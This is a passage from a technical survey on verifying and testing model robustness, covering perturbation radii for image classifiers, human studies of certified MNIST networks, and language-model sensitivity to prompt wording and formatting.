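| Activity | 0.01 | 0.7 | out of memory | timed out |
| Activity | 0.01 | 0.8 | timed out | timed out |
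| Activity | 0.01 | 0.9 | timed out | proved in 11 s |
| Activity | 0.01 | 0.99 | proved in 2.5 s | proved in 7.2 s |

The 2024 tool handled only the law-school network. On the others it timed out, ran out of memory or reported violations that turned out to be false.

The counterexample is a pair of inputs that differ by at most 0.01 in each of the 561 readings. The network assigns them different activities, each with more than 60% confidence. Any such pair also violates the asymmetric version, so that version fails too at this radius and threshold, although TwoSafe ran out of memory when testing it directly.

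A proof of the asymmetric version also proves the symmetric one at the same threshold and at every higher threshold. For the particle detector at τ = 0.9, proving the asymmetric version took 0.7 seconds, while proving the symmetric one took 38 seconds. It therefore makes sense to try the asymmetric version first, even if the system needs only the symmetric one.

The number of neurons was a poor guide to how hard a network was to verify. The activity network has more relus than the ACAS Xu network and over a hundred times as many inputs, yet TwoSafe needed no splits for any of the cases it proved on the activity network. The symmetric proof for ACAS Xu at τ = 0.6 took 168,798 splits. The activity network's training included a penalty on large weights, which probably made it easier to verify. The ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers, and approximation errors can build up from layer to layer.

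### What the radius means in each domain

For the activity network, the two radii, 0.001 and 0.01, are 0.05% and 0.5% of each input's range. Covering the error of a sensor accurate to within 1% of its range would require a radius of 0.02, twice the larger one. Athavale and colleagues did not derive their radii from the accuracy of real sensors, so the proofs do not show that the network can tolerate ordinary measurement errors.

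The same radius is relatively larger for ACAS Xu because the proof covers only a small box within the network's domain. In this box, two of the five inputs have a range of 1, one has a range of 0.08 and two have a range of 0.05, so the radius is 0.1% of the widest ranges and 2% of the narrowest. The larger percentage comes from shrinking the domain, so it does not make the result stronger. "Global" here means every pair of inputs in the box, and the proof does not cover flight situations outside it.

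The activity proof has the opposite problem, because its domain contains every combination of 561 readings between −1 and 1, including many that no human movement would produce. A proof for this domain covers all the realistic inputs, but a counterexample may be a meaningless combination of readings, so a developer would need to check whether anything like it could occur in use. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that restricting such a property to meaningful inputs would require a formal description of them, which generally does not exist.

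### How steep a network must be to fail

At a small radius, only a very steep network can violate these properties. For example, in a violation of the symmetric version with τ = 0.9 and a radius of 0.001, one class leads another in score by more than 2.197 at the first input and trails it by more than 2.197 at the second. The gap between their scores must therefore change by more than 4.39 over a distance of 0.001, which requires a slope of about 4,400.

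A network can be very sensitive and still pass the symmetric version at τ = 0.9. If the slope of its score gap were 4,000, a perturbation of 0.001 could move the gap from 2 to −2. With two classes, the prediction would switch from 88% confidence in one to 88% confidence in the other. The network would still pass because neither prediction is above the 90% threshold.

An L∞ slope is the sum of the slopes for all the inputs, so the same total is less extreme for a network with more inputs. For each network, the next table uses the proof that rules out the violation with the gentlest slope.

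| Network and version | Radius | τ | Slope needed for a violation | Average per input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law school, asymmetric | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Activity, asymmetric | 0.001 | 0.6 | 405 | 0.7 |
| ACAS Xu, symmetric | 0.001 | 0.6 | 811 | 162 |
| Particle detector, asymmetric | 0.001 | 0.9 | 2,197 | 137 |

By this measure, the law-school and activity proofs are much more informative than the other two. They rule out label changes that moderate slopes could cause if the slopes all acted in the same direction. The particle-detector and ACAS Xu proofs rule out only failures that would need an average slope of more than 100 per input. A network whose slopes stay below these values everywhere satisfies the property automatically, and a Lipschitz bound could prove it without comparing any labels.

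### Proofs that hold because nothing is confident

Both versions hold trivially if no input in the domain reaches the confidence threshold. TwoSafe quickly checks for this by running the network at the centres of its zonotopes, and it found sufficiently confident inputs for every network except ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu has five classes, so its confidence can be as low as 20%, and it may not exceed even 60% for any input in the box. The long running times don't rule this out, because TwoSafe may have needed thousands of splits to show that no confident predictions exist.

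One of the 2024 results appears to be a case of this. Athavale and colleagues reported that a credit-risk network was robust at all input distances for confidence of at least 75%. They found violations at lower thresholds, so the network assigns both labels. If it gave any applicant more than 75% confidence, pairing that applicant with one given the other label would produce a violation at a large enough distance. If the result holds at every distance, then no applicant gets more than 75% confidence, and the proof rules out nothing.

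A developer can also produce this outcome by rescaling the scores. Dividing both scores of the two-input classifier by 10 changes no label, but its confidence then never exceeds 82% in the domain, so both versions hold at τ = 0.9 for any radius. The 2024 paper acknowledges that networks with low confidence can pass trivially, and responds that an accurate network should not be so underconfident. However, these proofs do not check calibration. A simple safeguard is to report the share of real test inputs above the threshold alongside each proof, because a guarantee that covers only 2% of them is of little use, even if it is not empty.

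### Confidence can still move

Neither version limits confidence shifts in general. A network can satisfy both even if a tiny perturbation lowers its confidence from 99% to 51% or raises it from 51% to 99%, as long as the label stays the same. The attacks that reverse the confidence ranking of right and wrong answers don't change any labels, so they could still work against a network with such a proof.

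Limiting how much scores can change would restrict changes in both labels and confidence. If the gap between any two scores can change by at most β within the radius, the asymmetric version holds for every threshold of at least 1/(1 + e^(−β)), and the symmetric version for every threshold of at least 1/(1 + e^(−β/2)). In the two-input classifier, a radius of 0.25 gives β = 0.75, so these thresholds are 68% and 59%. The same limit gives the earlier floor of 77.7% for confidence at (1, 0), which neither label property would guarantee.

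Such limits are still hard to prove at larger radii. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, bound the output change directly for all nearby pairs of inputs. For ACAS Xu they used a radius of 0.1, a hundred times TwoSafe's, and allowed seven minutes per problem. An existing verifier solved 42 of the 230 problems, and their method solved another 67.

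## Choosing the neighbourhood size for digits and photographs

Researchers mostly test image classifiers with a few customary radii. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and L∞ distances, these are 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 8/255 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. A test shows very little if the radius is too small, and a radius that is too large requires the network to keep the same label even when the picture has become something else.

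### Where 0.3 and 8/255 came from

An early argument for a particular size was based on how computers store images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a classifier's output should not change when the input changes by less than one brightness step, usually 1/255. They changed a network's label for an ImageNet photograph using a radius of 0.007, which was one such step after the network had rescaled its inputs.

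For MNIST they used 0.25 and justified it differently. Nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank, so a classifier should cope if pixels vary by up to 0.25 in either direction. They added that people can easily read images altered this much.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks with neighbourhood radii of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They wanted each neighbourhood to contain images that look alike to people, but did not derive either radius from measurements of perception. Under their strongest attacks, the networks were 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on MNIST fell sharply just beyond 0.3, so the network had learned to resist perturbations only slightly larger than those used in training.

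Researchers began routinely testing new attacks on these networks, which probably helped to make their radii customary. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then fixed 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of classifiers. They took the values from earlier papers, on the understanding that changes within these radii should not alter an image's true label. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) had already used radii up to 16/255 on ImageNet, because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all.

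### The same radius in another distance

If every one of n input values changes by ε, the L2 distance is ε√n. The customary radii therefore permit very different L2 changes.

| Dataset | Values per image | L∞ radius | Largest L2 change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 |

The ImageNet radius is half the CIFAR-10 radius but allows an L2 change up to 3.5 times as large. At a fixed L∞ radius such as 4/255, doubling an image's width and height doubles the largest possible L2 change.

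The number of inputs also affects how much the output can change. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that if a linear score has n weights of average size m, an L∞ change of ε can move it by εmn. If m is 0.01, the usual radii could move the score by 2.4 on MNIST, 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 23.6 on ImageNet. Networks with more inputs usually have smaller weights, which offsets some of this effect.

Converting a radius doesn't make two neighbourhoods equivalent. Croce and colleagues also rank CIFAR-10 classifiers with an L2 radius of 0.5. A single value can then change by 0.5, about 16 times the L∞ limit, but if all 3,072 values change equally, each can change by only 2.3/255. Neither neighbourhood contains the other, so a classifier can do well in one ranking and badly in the other.

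### How far apart the classes are

One way to choose the radius ε from the data is to measure how close images of different classes are. If two such images are less than 2ε apart, their neighbourhoods overlap, and no classifier can be right throughout both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the smallest L∞ distances between images of different classes in four datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes. The last column is half the smallest distance between training images of different classes.

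| Dataset | Radius in their tests | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Largest radius without overlap in the training set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

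The SVHN figure excludes three of 73,257 training images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet had a few similar cases. Yang and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 for MNIST. The customary 0.3 also passes this test, but 0.4 does not.

They then proved that separated classes permit a classifier that is both accurate and smooth. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. Give each class a score equal to the distance from the input to the nearest image of that class, divided by r, and choose the class with the lowest score. The proof has three steps:

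1. Moving the input by some distance changes its distance to any class by at most that much, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r.
2. At an image from the dataset, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2.
3. Within r of that image, the correct score rises to at most 1 and the others fall to at least 1, so the label cannot change before the distance reaches r.

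For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106. Within a radius of 8/255, the correct score stays below 0.3 and every other score stays above 1.7.

*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) notes that a classifier that makes no training errors must have outputs that change sharply wherever training images of two classes lie close together.

The theorem shows that a suitable classifier exists, but training may not find it. Yang and colleagues searched around each CIFAR-10 test image for the steepest change in output. The average was 426 for an ordinary network and 13 for one trained with TRADES, a method that discourages output changes near each image. The smoother network was 49% accurate under attack, compared with 0% for the ordinary one, but its accuracy on clean images was 84% instead of 94%. Yang and colleagues attribute this loss to the training methods, partly because the smoother networks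 did far better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout during training raised accuracy under attack to 52% with no loss on clean images, which supports their explanation, although most of the gap remained.

### What people can still recognise

A second way to choose the radius is to ask people whether they notice a change, or whether they would now name a different object. These two questions can give very different radii. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) treats them as equivalent, describing 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible and therefore as a radius within which the true label stays the same. For SVHN it uses 4/255, because many of those images have low contrast, which makes smaller changes visible.

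Papers disagree about whether a change of 8/255 is imperceptible. In trials reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people rarely detected small perturbations but were much better at detecting large ones. The paper suggests that 8/255 may be too noticeable for a successful attack. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also calls 8/255 on CIFAR-10 unrealistically strong, because even simple detection programs catch nearly all the altered images. But *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes changes of 16/255 as barely detectable and says the class becomes hard to recognise at about 30/255.

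Whether people notice a change matters when an attacker has to escape attention. If a network must cope with a dirty lens, visible changes are a fair test as long as the object is still recognisable. A radius of 8/255 seems to keep most CIFAR-10 images recognisable, since the published examples of altered meaning start at about three times that radius.

The choice of radius is harder to justify for MNIST. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) lists 0.3 both as its ordinary training radius for MNIST and among the larger radii used to produce visible changes, which it describes as big enough to change an image's true class. Mądry and colleagues observed that an L2 change of 4.5 on MNIST could confuse even people, yet their L∞ neighbourhood allows L2 changes of up to 8.4.

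### Blur, snow and brightness

The third way is to copy changes that happen in use, much as a sensor's tolerance can set the radius for a regression network. Wang and colleagues' survey lists blur, rain and snow, brightness changes and transmission errors as typical image corruptions. A tester applies each at several levels of severity, so the neighbourhood's size is a level of blur or snow instead of a distance between pixels. This fits well with how ISO/IEC describes a domain by its attributes.

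An L∞ radius is a poor substitute for such levels. Brightening every pixel of a photograph by 0.1 leaves the object recognisable, but it is an L∞ change of about 25/255, three times the customary radius. According to a study discussed below, carefully chosen changes of 25/255 can make people mislabel CIFAR-10 images, so no single L∞ radius can include the brightening and exclude those changes.

Croce and colleagues rank classifiers by their accuracy on corrupted images, averaged over all corruption types and severities. They also publish the separate results, which a developer needs to spot, for example, a failure in heavy snow.

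### Changing a digit within a certified radius

A network can also be too insensitive, and may keep its label even when someone turns a 3 into a 5. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether classifiers with strong stability results make this mistake in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They altered digits so that people would see a different one, without changing any pixel's value by more than a stated amount.

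Their program started with 100 random MNIST test images. For each, it took training images of other digits and rotated, shifted, slanted and resized them to find a close match. It then moved the original towards that match, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand under the same kind of limit. In a separate attack, the program could change pixels by any amount but tried to change as few as possible. Its successful images differed from the originals in a median of 25 pixels.

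Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people chose the same new digit.

| Alteration | Success rate, program | Success rate, by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each pixel by at most 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Each pixel by at most 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| Few pixels, by any amount | 55% | not reported |

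Two of these rates may be slightly too high. For the few-pixel attack, the paper reports 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107. An earlier version, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), gives 48 instead of 55 for this attack, and 14 instead of 21 for the program at 0.3. The higher figures probably include every image whose most common answer changed.

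The group then tested a network with a formal guarantee that, for 87% of MNIST test images, it would give the correct test label after any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images the program had altered within that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched what people now saw on only 63% (60% according to the paper's introduction). On the hand-edited images, it matched what people saw on 12%, about as often as guessing would.

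The proof is mathematically correct. It guarantees that the network's label will not change, and it didn't, even when people saw a different digit. The mistake was to assume that the true label also stays the same everywhere within a radius of 0.4.

Undefended networks made this mistake less often. On the 21 images that the program had successfully altered at 0.3, an undefended network's answers matched people's on seven (33%), while a network trained for stability at 0.3 matched on none. The sample is small, but agreement also fell steadily as the training radius increased. Even networks trained for radii below 0.1 matched people's answers on these images less often than an undefended one did.

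### How a network can be stable and wrong

For example, suppose a classifier first turns every pixel above 0.5 into pure ink and every other pixel into blank, and then reads the digit. If the original pixels are exactly 0 or 1, changing each by up to 0.4 leaves ink at 0.6 or more and blank at 0.4 or less. The first step then restores the original image, so the label is provably stable at any radius below 0.5. But a person can see the faint new strokes that the classifier erases. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that become identical after this step.

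Real defences may work in much the same way. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) found that a leading L∞ defence did little better than this kind of rounding.

Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits, not altered ones. A network can also learn shortcuts that work only on such data. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting bright pixels. The count helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and is hard to disturb with small changes, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained for large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

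### Why separated classes do not protect each image

A radius smaller than the average distance between classes can still be too large for some images. Suppose one handwritten 3 can become another digit at a distance of 0.2 and a second only at 0.6. A radius of 0.3 is below the average of 0.4 but too large for the first image. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others, and warned that one radius may not suit a whole dataset.

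Yang and colleagues used the smallest distance between classes, which is much safer than using an average but still isn't enough. They found that radii up to 0.369 cause no overlap between MNIST training images of different classes, yet people saw new digits in images altered by 0.3. Those altered images weren't in the dataset they measured. Adding one with its new label would put two classes at most 0.3 apart and cut the largest radius without overlap to 0.15 or less. A classifier built from the original images by the theorem's method would wrongly give the altered image its old label.

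This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that all possible images of each class are far enough apart. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples, and that curated datasets can create a false sense of security. Half the class separation is best treated as an upper limit on the radius, because any larger radius causes a conflict and a smaller one can still be too large.

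### Does the problem extend to photographs?

Yang and colleagues argue that accuracy and stability need not conflict, because the radii normally used are much smaller than the distance between classes. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the conflict is unavoidable under any distance measure that does not match human judgement. Suppose the nearest image with a different meaning is at distance ε* from the original, and some image with the same meaning is farther away. A network that is stable only up to ε* may misclassify the farther image, but one that is stable beyond ε* must misclassify the nearer one.

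These arguments are compatible. The first shows that a network can correctly classify every image in a well-separated dataset and all nearby inputs that deserve the same label, while the second shows that no single fixed radius covers every input that deserves the same label. Croce and colleagues take a similar view, calling stability at small radii necessary but not sufficient.

Tramèr and colleagues used only MNIST in their experiments with human labels because it was the only image task on which networks had become stable at large radii. For photographs, they rely on examples. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is an L2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. They also cite research in which changes of 16/255 made an ImageNet cat look like a shower-curtain print. In other researchers' work on CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 made people mislabel images, and changes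 of 32/255 blended one class into another.

The evidence against a radius of 0.4 on MNIST is strong, and 0.3 is too large for a substantial minority of digits. The evidence against 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet is much weaker, because the cited examples require radii three to four times as large. Small or faint objects could still be exceptions.

### A radius for each image

The natural alternative to a fixed radius is ε*(x), the smallest change that would make people assign image x to a different class. This is hard to measure because, although each altered image that people relabel gives an upper limit, no verifier can check human judgement throughout a neighbourhood to give a lower limit. Tramèr and colleagues proved that designing a distance that always matches human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

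For some images, contrast sets an upper limit on the radius that is easy to calculate. If an object differs from its background by k in brightness, changing both by k/2 can make the object disappear, so the radius must be below k/2. For an MNIST digit with pure ink on a blank background, the limit is 0.5. Mądry and colleagues note that any image can be made uniformly grey at that radius. For a faint house number with a contrast of 16/255, the limit is 8/255, which helps to explain the smaller radius for SVHN. A developer could calculate both this limit and half the distance to the nearest image of another class, then use a radius well below the smaller value.

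Researchers can also change what counts as a small perturbation. Croce and colleagues list research on changes to geometry, colour, and the internal features from which a generator network produces an image. Such changes can alter pixel values substantially without changing the image's meaning. The 2025 paper on adversarial training describes a related approach that aims to preserve the salient information in training images.

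Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied how a network classifies images changed beyond recognition. His program changes an image by at least a chosen L2 distance while preserving the network's original label. On CIFAR-10 it went up to a distance of about 16, nine times the largest L2 change possible when each pixel value changes by at most 8/255. The images became coloured noise, but the network kept its label with nearly 100% confidence. A second, separately trained network recognised only 49% of them. A five-person pilot also found a gap between people and the network, but was too small to measure it precisely.

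Distance was again a poor measure of how much an image's meaning had changed. When Borji added random noise of the same L2 size instead, the second network recognised only about 15% of the images. Adversarial training did not make the attack less successful, so making a network stable at a small radius did not prevent it from being too stable at a large one.

Tramèr and colleagues counted only images that people assigned to a new class, whereas many of Borji's images no longer belong to any class. These images have no correct label to compare with a network's answer, but they can still be used to test its confidence, which should fall as the object disappears. A network that stays almost certain is not sensitive enough.

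## Language models under reworded prompts

Text cannot be changed as slightly as a photograph, in which each pixel can become a little brighter. Changing one word can leave a sentence's meaning intact or turn it into a different question, as when "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" becomes "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" Testers of language models therefore define a neighbourhood by listing the permitted edits, such as typos, paraphrases, and changes to the layout or the order of options.

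The number of ways to alter a prompt grows quickly with the number of edits. A 60-character sentence has 59 pairs of adjacent characters to swap, and about 1,700 ways to make two swaps. The number of possible paraphrases has no clear limit, so testers usually try a small sample.

### Edits that should and should not matter

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method. Its invariance tests use edits, such as typos, that should not change the output. Its directional tests use edits that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

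One directional test added negative phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets about airlines. A model failed if its sentiment score became more positive by over 0.1. The table shows how often three commercial services and two research models failed. The draft of ISO's Part 3 borrows the version of this test that adds positive phrases.

| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
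| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Add a positive phrase | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Swap two adjacent characters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Add a random link or username | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |

The first two rows are directional tests and the others are invariance tests. Neither kind needs correct labels, because each compares a model's outputs before and after the edit.

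Invariance tests and directional tests both miss some confidence shifts. A model fails an invariance test only if its label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1, so the test does not detect any shift that leaves the label unchanged, just as a label test on images does not. A directional test limits movement in only one direction, so a model whose output stays the same when the phrase is added also passes.

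CheckList can also reveal that the same model is too sensitive to some edits and not sensitive enough to others. Ribeiro and colleagues tested models that decide whether two questions are duplicates. When the only difference was "before" in one question and "after" in the other, BERT failed to tell them apart 98% of the time and RoBERTa 34%. When the group paraphrased a question, for instance by replacing "Can I" with "Do you think I can", BERT failed to recognise the duplicate 69% of the time and RoBERTa 25%.

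### Three measures on one table

The models in those tests were trained for a single task. Newer language models receive the task as part of a written prompt, so a tester can also reword the instructions while leaving the input unchanged. For example, a company that uses a model to sort customer messages into "refund" and "delivery" could try four wordings of the instructions on the same messages.

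| Message | Correct answer | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | refund | refund | refund | refund | refund |
| 2 | refund | refund | delivery | refund | delivery |
| 3 | delivery | delivery | delivery | delivery | delivery |
| 4 | delivery | refund | delivery | refund | refund |
| Accuracy | | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |

The spread is the gap between the best and worst accuracy, here 25 percentage points. It can miss changes in individual answers that cancel out. The model is equally accurate with wordings A and B, but its answers differ on half of the messages.

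Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed a measure of sensitivity that a developer can calculate without knowing the correct answers. For each message, the developer finds the share of answers, across all the wordings, that falls into each of C classes. The message's sensitivity S is the entropy of these shares, calculated as for class probabilities, divided by its maximum, ln C. S is 0 for messages 1 and 3, 1 for message 2 and 0.81 for message 4, so the average is 0.45.

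Their second measure, consistency, compares two messages that belong to the same class. If the shares are p₁ to p_C for one and q₁ to q_C for the other, then

consistency = 1 − (|p₁ − q₁| + … + |p_C − q_C|) / 2

The two refund messages have a consistency of 0.5, and the two delivery messages 0.25. The group's average for a class also pairs each message with itself, which raises these figures to 0.75 and 0.625, but the difference is negligible with hundreds of messages. When sensitivity is high, high consistency means that rewording causes similar mistakes throughout the class, so a better prompt may fix them all, while low consistency suggests that the model itself may be the problem. Neither measure shows whether the answers are right.

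Errica and colleagues used sensitivity to improve a prompt. They asked Llama 3 to classify questions by the kind of answer required, using 30 wordings of the instructions. The ten most sensitive questions all concerned dates, such as when the telephone was invented, and 51% of the answers were right. After the group added a sentence explaining that dates belong in the "number" class, 86% were right. They wrote the sentence after looking at these ten questions, so the gain on new questions could be smaller.

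### Repeating the same prompt

A language model normally picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A tester who runs each wording only once may mistake this randomness for an effect of the wording.

Chance alone can produce large differences in accuracy. If a model guesses at random on 100 yes-or-no questions, the best and worst of ten runs with the same prompt will typically differ by about 15 percentage points. A 15-point spread across ten wordings would then not be evidence that the model is sensitive to wording.

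Entropy has the same problem. In the table, the answers to message 2 are evenly split. The model might always answer "refund" under wordings A and C and "delivery" under B and D, or it might pick at random under all four, and S is 1 either way. To tell these cases apart, the tester can run each wording many times, calculate the entropy of the answers within each wording, and subtract the average from the entropy of all the answers together. Divided by ln 2, the difference is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

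Errica and colleagues reduced randomness in the model's outputs by setting its temperature to zero, which makes it pick the most probable word almost every time. That suits a test of how wording affects outputs, but a product that runs at a higher temperature will produce more varied outputs than such a test suggests.

### FormatSpread

The best-known evidence of extreme sensitivity comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They varied the capitalization, spacing, line breaks and punctuation of prompts, and whether options were labeled with letters or numbers, but kept the wording, questions and worked examples the same.

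The tests covered 53 tasks, each with a fixed set of valid answers. With only ten random formats per task, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points, and the largest for LLaMA-2-13B was 76. In one task, which asked for the type of stereotype in a passage, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised a model's accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among the four types would give about 25%, so with the colons the model probably chose one rare type almost every time.

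Testing every format on every question would take too much computation, so the group wrote a program called FormatSpread, which tests formats on small batches of questions. After each batch, it uses the results so far to draw a plausible accuracy for every format, then tests the format with the highest draw, so promising formats get most of the tests. Half of the tests go to finding the best format and half to finding the worst. With 320 formats per task, the median spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, and the largest spreads were 88 and 56 points.

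Spread depends on how many formats a tester tries, just as the largest change in an image neighbourhood depends on its radius. Sclar and colleagues estimated that trying 20 formats instead of 10 would raise the spread by at least 5 points for about 17% of tasks, so a spread is hard to interpret without knowing how many formats the tester tried.

The number of edits to a prompt is a poor substitute for the radius used to measure changes to an image. The group changed one feature of a format and then another, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about 33% of cases, the rate expected by chance. A tester therefore cannot estimate a slope from one small edit and use it to predict the effect of the next, although this works for small changes to an image.

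Good formats didn't transfer well between models either. If one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also beat it on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Comparing two models with a single format can therefore favour one of them by accident. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points under one format, switching to another reversed their order, again by at least 2 points, 14% of the time.

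### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring produces much of the reported sensitivity. A scoring program that looks for "B" may reject a response that gives the right option in words. Another common method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options instead of checking a written response, and the most probable option may differ from the answer the model would write.

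Researchers gave seven models 12 prompt templates on six sets of questions. They compared conventional scoring with a second language model that judged whether each response meant the same as the correct answer. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under conventional scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points under conventional scoring and 0.5 points under the judge. The paper also reports a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation, so they probably meant 1.7. The judge also made the ranking of the four open models much more consistent across templates, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

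On the mathematics questions, the conventional scoring program could recognise equivalent formulas, and it found about as little variation as the judge did. This supports the view that the extra variation it found on other questions came from rigid scoring, and that the judge was not simply missing real differences.

Some results from Sclar and colleagues also suggest that measured sensitivity to formatting depends on how answers are scored. Under exact matching, 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 11% when they ranked the options by probability. In the stereotype task, the format without colons did far better under ranking. Exact matching reversed the order for what appear to be the same two formats, with 61% for the one with colons and 33% for the one without. Because the result reverses with the scoring method, it is weak evidence of how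 well the model understood the prompt.

But the human check by Hua and colleagues limits their conclusion. People marked the responses to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, a model was right with some templates and wrong with others, which rigid scoring cannot explain because people did the marking. The share was 12% for short factual questions and 48% for a set of graduate-level science questions.

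The group reads the same result as evidence of stability, since correctness was the same across all 12 templates for 73% of questions. Their Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, which measures agreement, implies that two templates differ in correctness on at most about 9% of questions on average. The share of questions whose correctness changes somewhere among the 12 templates is higher, at 27%, because each extra template is another chance for a change. Average accuracy can stay almost constant despite these changes, as with wordings A and B in the invented table.

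Hua and colleagues seem right that average accuracy and model rankings were steadier than earlier work suggested, at least for the generation of models they tested. They did not rerun FormatSpread on its original models and tasks, so it remains unknown how much of the 76-point spread came from scoring. Their results also don't show that individual answers are insensitive to how the prompt is written. If a program has to read the output, a correct answer in the wrong form is still a failure, so a developer should score responses the way the product will use them.

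### Current models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture. The 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants. Each model answered every prompt six times, giving a baseline of repeated runs that many earlier studies lacked.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all four prompts in a family right, using four runs of each prompt. The five models averaged 86%. The last column below is the second column raised to the fourth power, the result to expect if failures on the four prompts were unrelated.

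| Model | Single try | Four runs of one prompt, all right | All 16 runs right | Expected if failures were unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 90.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 83.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 77.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 70.1% |
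| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 7.7% |

For the leading models, the share of families with all 16 runs right is close to the figure in the last column. It would be well above that figure if the four prompts in a family were interchangeable, because a model that failed one would tend to fail the others. Success therefore depends heavily on the details of each prompt.

Those details go beyond wording. A variant can rename things, reorder clauses or rearrange a picture, and its correct answer may differ from the original's. Some variants also seem harder than others. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed runs, while the other three prompts had 11 in total. The fall from 97% to 86% therefore measures reliability on closely related tasks, and only part of it is sensitivity, meaning a changed answer to the same question.

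Run-to-run variation also contributed to the shortfall. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and the other half came from prompts it sometimes got right.

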